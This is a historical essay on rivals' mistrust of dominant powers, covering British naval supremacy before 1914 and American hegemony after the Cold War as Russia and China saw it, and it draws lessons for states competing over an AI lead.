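The right policy therefore depends on which kind of rival one has. Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter and weaken it, but that an insecure state is a harder case because the same measures feed its fear. Jervis noticed that Americans who argued about these two approaches in the Cold War mostly disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about how international politics works. In *Psychology and Security*, he admits that he himself has given different answers over the years to whether the Cold War came from each side's search for security.

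Chinese officials, too, have reasons to exaggerate. If they can persuade other governments that American chip controls are a plot to keep China down, they may get the controls relaxed or find allies in resisting them. Public complaints are therefore weak evidence of fear. Sacrifices that a government tries to hide are stronger evidence, since it cannot be making them to impress anyone, but an aggressive state also has reasons for secrecy. Most governments in this position are probably both afraid and willing to exaggerate, so an American official who catches Beijing exaggerating should not conclude that it is unafraid.

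## British naval supremacy as Germany saw it, 1889-1914

In 1889 the British government adopted the two-power standard, a rule that its navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Parliament voted £21.5 million for 70 new ships. Ministers were thinking of France and Russia, because Germany had the strongest army in Europe but only a small fleet. The ministers called British supremacy defensive because Britain imported most of its wheat and could starve if it lost control of the sea, and its army was too small to conquer anyone in Europe. Many Britons also saw the navy as a service to the world, since it kept the oceans open to merchants of every country, while Britain let foreign goods into its own ports almost free of duty.

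Much of this was true. Germany's merchant fleet grew into the second largest in the world while Britain dominated the seas. But German leaders decided they could not rely on British goodwill, and from 1898 they built their own battle fleet.

### Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply

Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat with a German mother, knew Germany better than most of his colleagues. On 1 January 1907 he completed a secret memorandum on Britain's relations with France and Germany. He conceded that a state supreme at sea is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast. It would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear", and the rest of the world might combine to overthrow it. Britain could avoid this, he argued, only if its policy served interests that most other countries shared. Every country wants to stay independent, and Britain had its own reasons to protect weak states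 from strong ones. Countries also want to trade, and they would fear a protectionist country's navy more than a free-trading one's. Crowe thought each country would most like to rule the sea itself but, failing that, would prefer Britain to do so.

This is a better argument than a claim to good character, because it gives other countries a reason to expect Britain's good behavior to continue. But it was little comfort to Germany, because protecting weak states meant opposing whichever country was strongest on the Continent. Crowe described that opposition as almost a law of nature. By 1907 the strongest country was Germany, so the policy was a standing threat to it, even though it reassured weak states such as Belgium.

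Crowe was much less trusting of German promises. He accepted that German statesmen might be honest when they denied having designs on the British Empire, but he thought professions of benevolence proved nothing, because the statesmen might also be lying or might later be unable to keep their word. He considered it too risky for Britain to help Germany towards universal dominance in the blind confidence that it would use its power for everyone's good. He concluded that Britain did not need to know what Germany intended, because a Germany that drifted into dominance would be as dangerous as one that had planned it.

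A German could have made the same argument about Britain, which already had at sea the kind of preponderance that Crowe would not let Germany acquire. Crowe never drew the comparison, although he came close when he wrote that Germany would "clearly be wise to build as powerful a navy as she can afford".

Thomas Sanderson, who had been the Foreign Office's senior official until the previous year, replied to Eyre Crowe's memorandum on Germany in February 1907. He wrote that a foreigner reading British newspapers must see the empire as a huge giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes stretching in every direction, that screamed whenever anyone came near. If taking territory was immoral in itself, he thought, Germany's sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. He admitted that German diplomats could be rude and devious, but pointed out that their country was only 35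 years old, had powerful and discontented neighbours on both sides, and would not stop growing just because Britain disliked it. It would be a misfortune, he wrote, if Germans came to believe that the British lion would be in their path wherever they turned.

The two men also disagreed about an incident early in the Boer War, when the Royal Navy stopped three German mail steamers it suspected of carrying supplies to the Boers. Crowe saw Britain exercising one of the oldest rights of a country at war, and then generously waiving it when Germany complained. Sanderson remembered that the navy had searched two of the ships thoroughly and found nothing. He thought the British would have called the same treatment intolerable.

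In the margins of Sanderson's paper, Crowe objected that Britain had made repeated concessions without winning Germany's friendship. This was a reasonable point, and Sanderson did not really answer it. But the government barely considered Sanderson's view. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, sent Crowe's memorandum to the prime minister and four other ministers. Sanderson's successor, Charles Hardinge, was surprised that Sanderson had defended Germany and decided to do nothing further with the paper.

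### The risk fleet and the fear of another Copenhagen

The seizure of the mail steamers came at a convenient time for Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office. The German parliament had passed his first navy law in 1898, providing for 19 battleships. In 1900, with the public still angry about the steamers, it passed a second law that doubled the number to 38.

Tirpitz did not expect to match the Royal Navy. In February 1900 his officials at the Imperial Naval Office set out his reasoning in a draft memorandum, *The “Risk Fleet”*. They argued that Germany could not cut off British trade, because Britain had too many ships and bases overseas. But if Britain lost its home fleet, its army could not protect it, so Germany would be safe from attack if it could threaten that fleet with crippling losses. The officials calculated that the German battle fleet was a third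 as strong as Britain's under the first Navy Law and would be two-thirds as strong under the second. They did not think Britain could restore the old ratio, because it had trouble recruiting sailors and by 1920 would have to replace old ships with nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the first law.

Tirpitz's theory depended on Britain having other enemies. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain had 30 battleships, Germany had 20, and France and Russia had 20 between them. Britain could defeat Germany, but if it lost 15 ships in doing so, the French and Russians would outnumber its remaining fleet. A prudent British government would prefer not to fight and might make concessions instead. But if Britain were on good terms with France and Russia, its remaining 15 ships would be enough. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907,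 partly because of Germany's behavior, and this made Tirpitz's theory much less plausible.

Germany's naval buildup also had a dangerous middle stage. For perhaps twenty years, the German fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it, so Britain would have a strong reason to strike early. Germans knew that Britain had done this before. In 1807, fearing that Napoleon would take over neutral Denmark's fleet, Britain sent an expedition that bombarded Copenhagen until the Danes gave up their ships.

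Germans feared a sudden British attack even before Tirpitz built his fleet. In 1896 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, sent a public telegram congratulating the president of the Transvaal, Paul Kruger, on defeating a British raid. According to Crowe, the German government then prepared to protect its ships in case Britain attacked. Crowe took these preparations as proof that German leaders knew how hostile the telegram was. The preparations are also evidence that German officials thought such an attack possible.

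John Fisher, who became Britain's senior admiral in October 1904, made the fear worse. He suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet in harbour, and the king reportedly told him he must be mad. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty (Britain's naval ministry), said in a public speech that the navy would strike its first blow before the other side had time to read that war had begun. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming led parents in the port of Kiel to keep their children home from school. There is no sign that any British cabinet considered such an attack. Fisher may have wanted Berlin to hear such talk and think war hopeless. If so, the talk also helped Tirpitz persuade Germans that they needed more ships.

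### From the *Dreadnought* to the Haldane mission

According to the International Churchill Society (2017), the British also felt increasingly insecure from 1889 onwards, despite their naval supremacy. In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that was faster than any other and had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany had a much smaller lead to overcome. In 1908 the Reichstag agreed to begin building four large ships of the new type every year until 1911.

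The following year the British panicked. The Admiralty believed that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme, and some politicians warned that it might have 21 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government had been arguing about whether to order four or six, and ended up ordering eight. Germany had nine in service in the spring of 1912. Winston Churchill, then a minister who wanted the money for social reform, opposed the larger programme but had accepted faster building by the end of 1909, according to Churchill Archive's *The Origins of The First World War*. He took charge of the navy in October 1911.

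In January 1912 the two governments tried to negotiate. Britain wanted Germany to accept its superiority at sea and to build no more ships than existing law required. In return it offered to help Germany acquire colonies, and proposed that each promise not to join in aggression against the other. Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February and came back with the text of a new German navy law that would add three large ships over six years and keep many more of the existing ones ready to fight all year round.

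Grey then offered a declaration that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and join no combination that aimed at one. The Germans wanted him to add that Britain would stay neutral if anyone forced a war on Germany. Grey refused, because a German government could say that almost any war had been forced on it, and Britain would then have to stand aside while Germany defeated France. But the Germans could see that Grey's version left Britain to decide what counted as provocation.

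Churchill's reply to the new law was a formula. Britain would have 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany under the old law, and would build two more for every German ship beyond it. This is how it worked out over six years:

| German programme | New German ships | New British ships | British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| New law as drafted | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| New law after Germany dropped one ship | 14 | 25 | 11 |

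Every extra ship Germany built would therefore leave it one ship further behind. Churchill told Fisher privately that nothing would dishearten the Germans more than proof of this. He named Germany openly when he presented the 1912 estimates to Parliament (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912–13*). He also said that costs would rise in any case, because the newest ships had 70,000-horsepower engines and burned far more fuel than the ships they replaced.

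### A necessity and a luxury

In a speech in Glasgow while Haldane was still in Berlin, Churchill (1912) called the British navy a necessity that meant "existence to us" and the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury" that meant "expansion to them". He argued that the Royal Navy, however supreme it became, could not menace a single village on the Continent, whereas Britain would lose everything if it lost control of the sea. He added that if other countries built more ships, Britain's margin would grow.

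In London, Churchill's statement seemed close to fact, and he seems to have meant it as a reassurance as well as a warning. In Germany, people angrily repeated the phrase *Luxusflotte*, "luxury fleet". According to *Naval Supremacy*, a press report cabled from London two days later, even The Times thought the word unwise, because Germans had sea trade of their own to protect. German factories and farms needed imported cotton, ores, fodder and fertilizer, and the ships that carried them had to pass the British Isles. Churchill had treated this dependence on the sea as a matter of choice.

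In April 1912 Churchill wrote a letter for the German emperor to read, saying he supposed it was difficult for either country to realize how formidable it appeared to the other. He then explained at some length why Germans found it almost impossible to appreciate how the British felt as an island nation, but he did not discuss what the British might be failing to appreciate about Germany's position.

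Churchill went further in a January 1914 memorandum urging the Cabinet to pay for four more battleships. He wrote that Britain had taken an immense share of the world's wealth and trade while other nations were weak or divided, that it had all the territory it wanted, and that its claim to enjoy its possessions undisturbed "often seems less reasonable to others than to us". The original text added that Britain had acquired those possessions mainly by violence and kept them largely by force, but he cut those words when he published the memorandum in 1923. Sanderson had used much the same observation to argue for accommodating Germany where Britain could, while Churchill used it to argue for more ships, since countries with a grievance might one day act on it.

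Churchill did make one offer that might have helped. In 1912 and again in 1913, he proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building any large ships. Maurer (2014) thinks Germany would have served its own interests better by working with him, which seems right in hindsight. But the German government considered the idea nonsense. A holiday would have saved both countries a great deal of money without changing Britain's lead. The emperor replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies.

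Germany largely gave up the race. In March 1913, The Spectator reported, Churchill told Parliament that the two governments practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets, though they had made no bargain. Britain's naval estimates for 1914 were £51.55 million, the largest ever according to The Spectator (1914), and about twice what Germany was spending on its navy. When war began that August, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and similar large ships to Germany's 17. Churchill's plan to dishearten the Germans had worked, but only at sea. Germany spent its money instead on a much larger army, which it could use against France and Russia before British ships had much effect.

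### What Britain did with its power

Britain never attacked the German fleet in harbour, and when war broke out it was still negotiating over colonies on terms that favored Germany. Germany had much better reason to fear for its trade. In December 1908 Charles Ottley, a naval officer and secretary of Britain's main defence committee, wrote that the Admiralty had long counted on strangling Germany at sea, and that he expected a long war to leave grass growing in the streets of Hamburg.

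That same month, Ottley was one of Britain's delegates at a conference in London on the rules of war at sea. The delegates agreed that a navy could seize food only if it was going to the enemy's armed forces or government, and could not stop food bound for a neutral port on suspicion that it would travel on to the enemy. Under these rules, Germany could have kept importing food through Rotterdam during a war. Britain signed this Declaration of London in 1909, but the House of Lords blocked the law that would have put it into effect. When war came, the British government announced that it would follow the declaration with some changes, which soon removed nearly all its protection for German food. It abandoned the declaration entirely in 1916. Perhaps nobody meant to deceive Germany. Diplomats and a Liberal cabinet made the promise in peacetime, and keeping it in a war for survival would have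 meant giving up Britain's best weapon.

Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that British planners had prepared a sudden attack on the German economy, using Britain's control of shipping, insurance, banking and telegraph cables. Other historians doubt that the government ever fully adopted the plan. If Lambert is right, Britain largely gave it up within weeks of going to war because it was hurting British and American business too much, and turned to a slower blockade.

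The German government later blamed the blockade for 763,000 civilian deaths, while a 1920s study put the figure at 424,000. Neither number can be exact, because the food shortages also had other causes. The German army had taken farm workers and horses, explosives factories used nitrogen needed for fertilizer, and officials managed the food supply badly. Germany was also trying to starve Britain with submarines. But the blockade showed that the claim that the British navy could not menace a Continental village was plainly wrong.

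Within days of the armistice of November 1918, Germany handed over most of its modern fleet and could no longer resist at sea. The armistice kept the blockade in force, and the Allies said only that they contemplated supplying food as necessary. They spent months arguing with Germany and each other about who would provide the ships and whether Germany could pay in gold, which France wanted for reparations. In March 1919 Churchill, by then war minister, told Parliament that it was repugnant to use starvation against women and children after the fighting had stopped, and urged a quick settlement. The first food arrived late that month, and the blockade did not end until July, after Germany had ratified the peace treaty. The Allies were not especially cruel by the standards of the time, but they had other priorities, and without a fleet Germany could not press them to put its needs first.

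### German fear and German ambition

None of this shows that Germany built its fleet out of fear. In 1961 the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to make it a world power and were willing to risk a general war to do so. Volker Berghahn later concluded from the naval archives that Tirpitz had planned to challenge British supremacy, not merely to survive it. A fleet meant to protect distant trade would have needed long-range cruisers, but Tirpitz built short-range battleships and kept them in the North Sea. Paul Kennedy, in a passage that Weapons and Warfare quotes, compared them to a sharp knife held a few inches from Britain's jugular vein. On this view, British assurances failed because they did not offer what Germany wanted.

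Other historians give fear a larger role. In a 1966 article, Jonathan Steinberg traced the fear of another Copenhagen through the German government and navy, and showed that many of the people who expressed it were sincere. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), doubts that German ships were the main reason Britain turned to France and Russia, which could do the British Empire more harm than Germany could. If Clark is right, Germany was only partly responsible for the hostile grouping it faced.

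Some of the best evidence that Germany feared British naval power is in the German army's secret war plan. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, decided not to invade the Netherlands on the way to France, although the route would have given his armies more room. He wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could import supplies if Britain closed the sea. He made this sacrifice in secret, so the fear was probably genuine, but the same plan sent the German army through neutral Belgium.

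Germany's diplomacy also suggests that it wanted more than safety from a British attack. Grey's declaration of 1912 might have nearly satisfied a government that feared only such an attack. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted British neutrality in a war on the Continent, and he asked for it again on 29 July 1914. He offered not to take any French territory in Europe but would not promise the same for France's colonies. Ambition probably explains why Germany began building its fleet, while fear helps explain why so many Germans supported it and why stopping was so hard. Britain and Germany were caught in the cycle of precaution and suspicion that Jervis described, but ending it would not have resolved the conflict over Germany's aims on land.

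### Where the comparison with AI fails

British naval supremacy was never a decisive advantage. The Royal Navy could not reach Berlin, and Britain needed more than four years and allies with large armies to win the First World War. A German government that distrusted every British promise could still rely on millions of soldiers. A country whose rival had a decisive AI advantage would have no comparable protection.

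The naval race also differs from the AI plans in the direction power was shifting. Britain had ruled the sea for most of a century and Germany was catching up, so Britain had a reason to strike early. Under the AI plans, the leader would gain a new advantage, perhaps quickly, and its rival would be tempted to strike.

Battleships were easy to observe, too. They took two or three years to build in docks that foreign attachés could sometimes visit, and the Reichstag published how many it had ordered. Even so, in 1909 the British forecast more than twice the true number of German battleships. Governments trying to judge each other's AI have much less to count. Crews also controlled their battleships, so neither side had to worry that the other would lose control of its fleet.

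Finally, Crowe's case for trusting Britain rested on its vulnerability. Britain needed foreign food and customers, and it could not have survived if the rest of the world had united against it. It therefore had selfish reasons to keep the seas open in peacetime, and it did so. An AI leader whose machines did most of its work might need very little from other countries, including their goodwill.

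## American hegemony after the Cold War as Russia and China saw it

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States had no military equal. Many Americans thought their country's dominance over the international system would be good for everyone. This dominance fell short of a decisive advantage, because Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody could have conquered China, but no state in modern times has come closer to one. The governments that most doubted American goodwill, Russia's and China's, are also the ones that anyone planning to secure an AI lead would most need to reassure.

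### Benevolent hegemony, as its supporters described it

In 1991 Pentagon officials began drafting a new Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document on strategy and military spending. Someone leaked the draft of 18 February 1992 to The New York Times. In the excerpts that MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) reprinted, the first objective is to prevent "the reemergence of a new rival" in the former Soviet Union or anywhere else. The drafters hoped to do this partly by creating an order in which potential competitors would feel that they "need not aspire to a greater role" to protect their legitimate interests. They also wanted the means to deter any competitor that still sought a greater role. *Choosing Primacy* (2018) describes the draft as a blueprint for keeping American supremacy while cultivating an open, democratic order.

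The leak embarrassed the government, and White House and State Department officials called the draft "dumb", according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008). Senator Joseph Biden attacked its "Pax Americana" thinking. Pentagon officials then replaced "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership", but kept most of the ideas. Foreign governments could read both versions, so the gentler wording probably reassured nobody. They could also reasonably wonder how much either version mattered, since Bill Clinton had won the presidency before the Pentagon published the final strategy in January 1993.

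The phrase "benevolent global hegemony" comes from *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, by the conservative writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan (1996). They argued that most major powers welcomed American leadership and that allies worried more about the United States leaving than about it dominating them. They wanted to add $60 billion to $80 billion a year to a defence budget of about $260 billion. They also suggested that the United States stay as strong as the next two powers combined, or perhaps the next three or four, as Britain had once tried to do with its navy. The presidents of Russia and China, Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin, had just denounced "hegemonism" together, which Kristol and Kagan thought Americans should take as a compliment. Their idea of benevolence did not extend to China's government, since they also wanted a strategy for "containing, influencing, and ultimately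 seeking to change the regime in Beijing".

Two years later, *The Benevolent Empire* (Kagan, 1998) made a more careful case by comparing the United States with the alternatives. The United States had rebuilt its competitors' economies after 1945 and risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect its allies. Kagan doubted that France, China or Russia would have done as well with the same power. He also thought foreign complaints were not very serious. When the Monica Lewinsky scandal seemed to threaten Clinton's presidency, newspapers that had deplored American arrogance began to worry about who would handle the Middle East. Kagan was probably right that most of the available hegemons would have been worse, but a government can agree with him and still prefer no hegemon.

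### Ikenberry's argument for restraint

The political scientist John Ikenberry's theory depended less on Americans being good. A well-known rival theory, by Kenneth Waltz, predicts that weaker states will join forces against the strongest one, because they can never be sure what it will do. Ten years after the Cold War they had not done so, even though about 80 percent of the world's military research and development took place in the United States. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) and his book *After Victory*, published the same year, explain this by the limits the United States had placed on its own power.

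One limit is the openness of American government. Congress, the courts and the press make it hard for a president to change course suddenly without anyone noticing, and foreign governments can lobby in Washington almost as domestic groups do. Ikenberry calls this a "penetrated hegemony". Another limit is binding, in which states that might become enemies join the same alliance. In the 1950s, France could tolerate West German rearmament because the new German forces belonged to NATO and American troops stayed in Germany. The United States also gave up some freedom of action in the alliance, and in return its partners cooperated willingly.

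Joint commands and overseas bases are a serious answer to the commitment problem, because a leading country that has spent decades building them cannot easily abandon them and break its promises. There is also good evidence that members of American alliances kept some real choice. France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to go, and the Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the American bases there. American forces left both times, whereas the Soviet army invaded Hungary when it tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956.

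But the restraints mostly protected countries inside the system. Ikenberry argued that great inequalities of power are least frightening between democracies, and his *After Victory* explains why relations among industrial democracies are stable. China belonged to no American alliance. In 1997 NATO gave Russia a consultative council but no veto over its decisions.

Even for allies, the restraints on American power depended on American leaders who valued them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over the objections of France and Germany. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry reconsidered his argument in light of that war and what he called the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order he had described. The open political system that made American power easier to watch also let voters choose a president who disliked the institutions that restrained that power.

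### What Russian leaders heard about NATO

In early 1990 Soviet troops were still in East Germany, and Western leaders wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's consent to a united Germany inside NATO. On 9 February the American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The treaty on German reunification, signed in September, restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany but did not limit NATO's expansion into Poland or any other country.

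Historians still argue about whether this amounted to a promise. Kramer, a historian at Harvard, calls the pledge a myth, arguing that the conversations concerned only Germany. But the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017) includes a British record of a conversation three days before Baker met Gorbachev, in which the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said the Russians needed some assurance that if Poland left the Soviet alliance one day, it would not join NATO the next. According to Russia.Post, Genscher also told reporters, with Baker beside him, that the intention not to extend NATO applied to all the eastern countries. In March 1991, when the Soviet defence minister asked about eastern European interest in joining, the British prime minister, John Major, answered that nothing of the sort would happen.

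Gorbachev said in 2014 that NATO expansion had not come up while he was in office, but that it violated the spirit of the German agreements (*The Moscow Times*, "Gorbachev on Russia and Ukraine"). Shifrinson takes a similar view of the spirit of the talks in *Deal or No Deal* (2016). This seems about right, since Western leaders made no binding promise but several encouraged Soviet leaders to expect that NATO would not expand. Gorbachev failed to get that in writing while he still had something to trade for it.

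Yeltsin had a clearer grievance. *Promises Made, Promises Broken?* (War on the Rocks, 2016), by the political scientist James Goldgeier, draws on the American record of an October 1993 meeting. Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, described to Yeltsin a Partnership for Peace open to Russia and the whole former Soviet bloc. Yeltsin asked whether this meant partnership and not membership. Christopher said it did, and that there would not even be associate members. Yeltsin called the idea a stroke of genius. Christopher mentioned membership, as a "longer term eventuality", only after that. Eleven months later, Clinton told Yeltsin that NATO would expand.

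Goldgeier does not think anyone set out to deceive Yeltsin. Christopher and his adviser Strobe Talbott believed what they said, and were relieved to be saying it. But Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, wanted NATO to grow, and he won the argument in Washington over the following year. The Polish and Czech presidents had also pleaded with Clinton to let their countries in, with good reason given their history with Russia. A Russian official could accept all of this and still conclude that an American assurance lasts only until officials who disagree with it prevail in Washington.

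### From Kosovo to Putin's speech in Munich

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO on 12 March 1999. Twelve days later, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. It acted without the approval of the United Nations Security Council, where Russia or China could have vetoed the war. An independent international commission later judged the war illegal but legitimate. Many Russians saw a self-described defensive alliance attack a country that had not attacked any of its members.

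The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, under its exit clause, and invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Between 2003 and 2005, crowds protesting against rigged elections brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. American agencies and foundations had funded election monitors and civic groups in these "colour revolutions". American officials thought they were helping people get an honest count, and Ukraine's own supreme court annulled the fraudulent result there. Russian officials thought the United States might use the same method against them.

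Vladimir Putin brought these complaints together in February 2007, in his *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*. He described a unipolar world as one with "one master, one sovereign", and said that legal norms were coming to resemble one state's legal system. Kristol and Kagan had made almost the same observation with approval in The National Interest's *The Present Danger*, where they wrote that international norms really reflected American and western European principles. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Tenth Anniversary of Putin's Munich Speech* (2017), Russian officials had already made most of the speech's points, and it was mainly Putin's tone that struck the audience.

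One questioner told Putin that NATO was growing only because democratic states freely chose to join, and asked why he was afraid of democracy. Putin replied that countries had the right to choose their own security arrangements, but that this did not explain why NATO had to put military infrastructure on Russia's borders. Dean Acheson had taken the same view as the questioner when the Soviets objected in 1949.

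Putin's answer on missile defence is the most relevant to AI. He said the American system did not yet work well, but if it ever did, it would neutralize Russia's nuclear forces and leave the United States free to act as it liked. He then called President George W. Bush a friend and a decent person, and agreed that the system was not aimed at Russia. Russia would still build weapons to get past it, he said: "there is nothing personal. It is simply a calculation." Putin may have been flattering Bush, but his reasoning does not depend on thinking badly of any American. The site planned for Poland would have had only ten interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so he was reacting to what the technology might become. In 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons that he said could defeat American defences.

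However, Putin's statements are an unreliable guide to Russian motives. Blank thought, in *From Munich to Munich*, that Putin was demanding that the West abandon central and eastern Europe, as it had in 1938. Putin told the same audience that Russia would always operate strictly within international law. Russia fought Georgia the next year, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A state that only feared attack would have had little reason to annex its neighbour's provinces. Goldgeier notes that many people in Moscow think Russia is secure only if its neighbours are not. The United States could not have reassured them without sacrificing those neighbours.

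### China and the fear of "peaceful evolution"

The Chinese Communist Party feared above all that American ideas would bring it down without a war. In the 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of encouraging peaceful change inside communist countries, and Mao Zedong had his speeches circulated to senior officials as a warning. In November 1989, a few months after the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, Deng Xiaoping said that Western countries were waging a world war without smoke to make socialist states evolve peacefully.

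American leaders stated this hope openly. In March 2000 Clinton urged Congress to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization, arguing partly that trade and the internet would make Chinese people freer and the state weaker. He joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. The policy helped make hundreds of millions of people in China richer, so there was a good deal of benevolence in it. But to the Party, the same policy was both a benefit and a threat, much like Amodei's plan to send uncensored information to people living under autocracies.

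On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton apologized. The CIA said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office nearby, had used a faulty method to locate it, and had relied on databases that still showed the embassy at its old address. The agency later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and $28 million for the building.

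Few people in China believed this. They found it hard to accept that the country with the world's best satellites and most accurate bombs had used an old address. The Observer newspaper reported that autumn that the attack had been deliberate, citing unnamed NATO officers, but no document has come to light that proves it. An accident remains more likely, because bombing the embassy offered the United States very little for the trouble it was bound to cause. Yet the suspicion was a natural one, and it would be worse for a leader with a much larger advantage. The more capable a state appears, the less believable its mistakes become. (China's state media also waited several days before reporting Clinton's apology, while crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing.)

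In 2012, *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* described serious distrust between the two governments. Kenneth Lieberthal, who had worked in Clinton's White House, wrote about how American leaders saw China, and Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote about how Chinese leaders saw the United States. Both had good access to their own governments. Wang reported a strong belief in Beijing that Washington's ultimate goal was to preserve its dominance, and that it would therefore try to hold China back. Chinese officials widely regarded American talk of democracy and human rights as a tool of power politics. Lieberthal found American officials worried that Beijing saw the relationship as a contest only one side could win. Lieberthal and Wang did not think more meetings would fix the distrust, since the two governments already met often and the distrust was about long-term intentions.

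China's foreign ministry made the accusation official in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, published in February 2023. It lists political, military, economic, technological and cultural forms of hegemony, with examples from the colour revolutions to the power of the dollar. The part on technology describes American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s and presents the controls on Chinese companies as the same practice. Because Japan was an American ally, the example suggests that the United States will hold back any country that catches up, whatever its political system. The document is propaganda and leaves out a great deal, including Japan's later prosperity and China's own coercion of smaller countries. But Wang had described similar beliefs among officials eleven years earlier, so the ministry did not invent them for this document.

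The United States seemed to give up its claim to benevolent hegemony in its National Security Strategy of December 2025. The Trump administration blamed earlier foreign-policy elites for seeking permanent American domination of the world, and said the country would stop propping up the whole international order. Some Chinese experts saw an opportunity in this, but Li (2026), in *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals*, found others arguing that the apparent retreat was a deliberate trap. Another interpretation was that Trump was a "Nixon 2.0" taking a strategic pause.

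Li, a researcher in Singapore, warns against treating the most dramatic of these readings as China's view. Commentators produced them within hours, some from AI-written first drafts, and competed for attention with striking claims. Experts close to the trade and diplomatic bureaucracies tended to look for deals, while those in military and security institutions paid more attention to alliances and technology controls. Li worries that if alarming forecasts keep attracting attention, they will gradually make the debate more pessimistic.

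### Promises to Libya, Iran and Ukraine

Rivals also study what happened to other countries that accepted assurances. In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Bush said that Libya's good faith would be returned and that it could regain a secure and respected place among nations. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi, and a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited mission had drifted into regime change. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare for invasion. A plan of that kind is very unlikely, since nobody in 2003 foresaw the uprising,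 and Bush had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. But other governments could see that a nuclear weapon might have saved him.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly found that it was complying. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, arguing that the deal was too short and ignored Iran's missiles. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

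Russia's own record is worse. In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, about 1,900 in all, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In return, at the same summit where Yeltsin complained about NATO, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no binding commitments. The United States and Britain had promised very little help if someone broke the agreement, and American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

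| Assurance | Given | What happened | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO will not move east (spoken, disputed) | to the Soviet Union, February 1990 | three former Soviet allies joined, March 1999 | 9 years |
| Partnership, not membership (spoken) | to Russia, October 1993 | Clinton said NATO would expand, September 1994 | 11 months |
| Good faith in return for disarmament (public statement) | to Libya, December 2003 | NATO air campaign, March 2011 | 7 years |
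| Sanctions relief (written, not a treaty) | to Iran, July 2015 | United States withdrew, May 2018 | under 3 years |
| Respect for borders (signed memorandum) | to Ukraine, December 1994 | Russia seized Crimea, early 2014 | 19 years |

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember assurances that failed. The United States has kept its promise to defend West Germany, and then Germany, since 1955, and has defended Japan for even longer. But it made those promises to allies whose bases and factories it needed. The countries in the table had given up their bargaining power or were becoming too weak to use it. Apart from Putin in 2014, the leaders who gave these assurances may all have been sincere.

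### Why so few countries resisted

Most of the world did not act as if American power were a threat. Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. NATO has grown from 16 members in 1990 to 32 now. Michael Mastanduno, whom Ikenberry quotes, observed in 1997 that not even Russia or China had tried to organize a coalition against the United States. Kagan thought those who complained about American power wanted an equal say without paying for equal power, and pointed out that Europeans were cutting their defence budgets.

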